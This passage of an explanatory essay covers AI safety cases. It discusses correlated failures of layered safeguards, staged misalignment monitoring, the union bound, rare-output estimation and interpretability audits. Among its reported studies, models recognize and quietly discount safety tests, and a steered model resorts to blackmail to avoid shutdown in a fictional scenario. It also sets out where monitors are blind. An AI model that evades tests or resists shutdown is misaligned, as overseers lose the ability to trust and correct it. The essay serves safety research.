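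After a serious incident, researchers should investigate how the behavior arose in training, and the company should publish the findings. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. Such a model may have written training data for another model or graded its answers, so a fault can spread even after the misaligned model is gone.

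OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each new level of capability. Engineers certifying a modified aircraft can reuse much of the evidence about the original. A new language model may be able to do things that no test of its predecessor was designed to detect, so its developer can't assume that the old evidence still applies.

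OpenAI proposes dividing up the developer's work rather than the network. A company could follow all of these guidelines without knowing what a single neuron does. The guidelines therefore avoid the obstacles to decomposing a model, but they rely on tests and monitoring for assurance about its refusals and honesty.

### Three safeguards that each miss 5%

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's approach as defense in depth. The approach combines alignment training, sandboxes, software that blocks harmful use, and monitoring, so that one safeguard may catch what another misses. It is difficult to calculate how much safety this adds.

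Suppose a harmful reply does damage only if three safeguards all miss it, and each misses 5% of harmful replies. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

If all three miss exactly the same replies, the share is 5%, or 1 in 20, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. The separate miss rates are identical in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell which one applies.

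Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause that defeats all three at once, such as a subject that was missing from all their training data. That accounts for 0.5% of harmful replies. If the remaining misses are independent, the total share that gets through is

0.005 + 0.995 × (0.045 / 0.995)³ ≈ 0.0051.

| Share of each safeguard's misses with a common cause | Harmful replies that pass all three |
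|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 |
| A hundredth | 1 in 1,600 |
| A tenth | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 20 |

If a common cause accounts for just a tenth of the misses, the combined system's miss rate is about 40 times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness lowers that rate only from 0.51% to 0.50%, while reducing the common cause from a tenth of the misses to a hundredth lowers it to 0.06%. A developer in this position should look for a different kind of safeguard before adding another of the same kind.

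The only direct way to measure the combined rate is to test the safeguards together. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 8,000 harmful replies gets through, a developer would need to test about 24,000 independent harmful replies and catch all of them. Measuring a 5% miss rate for each safeguard takes only a few hundred examples, but multiplying those rates to estimate the combined rate assumes that the safeguards miss replies independently of one another.

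*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a safeguard in actual use. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude Fable 5's assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

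These figures don't show how many harmful conversations both methods miss, because the test includes only conversations that the classifier caught. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful conversations and the classifier flags 9,000 of them. Self-assessment flags 7,020 of those 9,000. It might flag all or none of the other 1,000, so both methods could miss from 0 to 10% of harmful conversations. If the two methods' misses were independent, the share would be 2.2%.

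Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is good evidence that the methods don't share all their blind spots. But the model that assesses the conversation also wrote the replies. If it answered a dangerous question because it failed to recognize the danger, it may fail again when it assesses the conversation.

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that every safeguard examines every reply. Monitoring often works in stages, with a method that uses few resources choosing what the more resource-intensive ones examine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal use that begins with probes on a model's activations. The next stages are a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

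If each stage of such a system receives only what the previous stage passed on, a harmful action escapes if any stage misses it. Three stages that each catch 95% of the harmful cases they receive together catch 0.95³, or about 86%, of the total. The later stages remove false alarms, but they can't recover anything the first stage missed. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which can show how the stages perform together.

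### When risks can be added up

The three stages miss about 14% of harmful cases, slightly less than the 15% obtained by adding their miss rates. This is an example of the union bound, which says that for any set of components

P(at least one fails) ≤ P(the first fails) + P(the second fails) + …

Suppose one component fails on 30 requests in a million and another on 20. At most 50 of those requests can involve a failure, or fewer if both components sometimes fail on the same request. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent.

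The union bound is a natural way to combine components that have small proved failure rates instead of perfect guarantees. In the two-step model of refusal, suppose part 1 fails to recognize at most 3 in 10,000 hazardous requests, and part 2 fails to refuse at most 2 in 10,000 recognized requests. The model then answers at most 5 in 10,000 hazardous requests, regardless of how the two kinds of failure are related.

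However, the bound limits harm only if every harm requires a listed component to fail. Without that condition, the correct statement is

P(harm) ≤ the sum of the failure rates + P(harm although no listed component fails).

The last term covers every other route to harm, including dangerous methods that people assemble from permitted answers. A partial decomposition gives no figure for this term, and a developer can't reduce it by improving the listed components or measure it by testing them one by one. The developer has to test the whole system or prove that the list is complete.

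The sum can also become too large to be useful. Keeping it below one in a million for an 80-layer model would require the average layer to fail less than once in 80 million cases. For the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, even a failure rate of one in a million per neuron would give a bound of 46%.

### An estimate instead of a worst case

When researchers turned explanations of small transformers into proofs, the worst-case errors soon overwhelmed the result, even though most of them would normally cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has worked on a method that accounts for this cancellation. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the idea. In a heuristic argument, one treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and then revises the estimate.

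For example, 8,169 pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Around a number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, there would be about 6,200 such pairs. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, and all primes except 2 are odd. Accounting for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and every larger prime lower it to about 8,250.

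The final estimate is within 1% of the truth, although nothing proved that it would be. The second estimate used more information than the first but was further off, so someone who stopped there would have had a sound reason to accept a worse answer. A heuristic estimate has no proved margin of error, so an incomplete set of arguments can make it too high or too low.

One hope for language models is to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton tried this with small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). One approach fits a probability distribution to the model's activations and extrapolates to the rare output. The other searches for inputs that make this output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. In these tests, both approaches did better than ordinary sampling,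 but searching for inputs did better than modeling the activations.

A reviewer could weigh a heuristic estimate alongside the other evidence in a safety case. The estimate can't replace a guarantee, because it is calculated as if connections that nobody has noticed don't exist. For the three safeguards, that assumption gives 1 in 8,000 when the true figure may be 1 in 200.

### What a finding about one part can support

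Finding a flaw requires the least knowledge of a model, because one confirmed example is enough. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests but was much better than earlier models at recognizing them. The researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. This seems to have stopped Sonnet from recognizing the tests, which made them informative again. The researchers used a single direction to reveal a problem with a safety result, without decomposing the model.

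More elaborate tools serve the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took a situation to be a test without saying so.

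This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. This is workable for someone looking for flaws, because a false lead wastes some time, while the evidence for a real flaw comes from the independent confirmation rather than from the tool that suggested it.

Monitoring is more demanding, because a monitor has to work on activity that nobody has checked. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic wants them partly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less complete record. In a safety case, a monitor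 like this could support a subclaim about how often the system catches a certain kind of behavior. That subclaim would rest on measured error rates, like those of the deception probes, and would need other safeguards alongside it.

A more complete decomposition doesn't necessarily make a better monitor. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders worked well for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

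Investigating an incident is easier in one respect because the prompt and the harmful action are already known. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security hole into monitoring code. The model might be confused or acting deliberately, and the right response depends on which. Lindsey writes that investigations of recent incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A correct explanation can help developers fix the cause and find other situations to test, but it doesn't show how often the model will misbehave for other reasons.

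A claim about what one component does can be well supported within narrow limits. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied two features that both respond to the word "green" and make words for green more likely. When they asked a model the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer to "red". Suppressing the other had no effect on that answer but changed the model's answer about the numerical code for green. So two components with nearly the same description can affect different answers.

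The same researchers tested features linked to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally refuses to do this. Strengthening one of the features made it resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. This is evidence of what that feature does in that scenario when it is unusually strong, but a contract would have to describe the feature's effect on every prompt the contract covers.

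Predicting such effects without an experiment is still difficult. Goel and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 groups of similar features and asked which one would change a model's answer. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to.

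Guaranteeing something about a whole model from its parts would require a complete decomposition, but two of the leading interpretability teams no longer make complete understanding their main goal. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team historically tried to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how these interact, but now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and others, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. Fewer people at these companies are therefore trying to achieve full decomposition, but the teams made these decisions based on which work would be useful soonest, which doesn't prove that full decomposition is impossible.

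### Progress or false comfort?

The argument for partial guarantees is that each one rules out something that could go wrong. Once a proof shows that no reply can bypass a classifier, reviewers can stop looking for a bypass and spend their time on the classifier's mistakes. In the union bound, the proof sets one term to zero. Unlike a test result, the proof also holds against cleverer attackers, who would have to break one of its assumptions or find a route it doesn't cover. On this view, proofs about the software are worth having even though nobody can prove the same things about the model inside it.

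Critics worry that a precise theorem about a small part of the system may draw attention away from the rest, which needs it more. Suppose the listed components account for 5 harmful replies in 10,000, and unlisted routes account for another 50. Making every listed component perfect reduces the total from 55 to 50. If people instead spent the same effort testing the whole system, and found and closed the routes behind half of the other 50, the total would fall to 30.

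Safety cases have had this problem before. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. They divided the risk into parts, but nobody properly examined the part that failed.

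David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a related complaint after leaving the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the culture rather than a missing rule, and thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Safety cases are meant to improve on reports like Robinson's, but a better format won't by itself give people more time to find what is wrong.

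A third position is that partial guarantees are useful only if their assumptions are explicit. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue this for vehicles and robots that use large AI models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They write that even a formally verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to what the whole system must do. In their approach, the contract for a camera system would state the weather and sensor quality it assumes. If those conditions no longer hold, the camera system should report "unknown" instead of passing on a confident guess.

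The proposed design also includes a fallback. A capable learned controller normally drives the vehicle, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when something looks unsafe. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a fixed refusal message, which is easy to verify because it is always the same. It is again difficult to know when to send it, whereas a vehicle's monitor can often check a measurable quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead.

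Zheng and colleagues' position seems the most convincing, because it explains when each of the other two is right. A partial guarantee is progress if people can see what it leaves out and then test that. It gives false comfort when they treat a claim about the software, or about one direction in the model, as a claim about everything the system does. Writing down the assumptions makes that mistake easier to spot, though nobody can write down an assumption they haven't noticed. OpenAI's dissent report is one way to look for unnoticed assumptions, if its writer has enough time before the next run begins.
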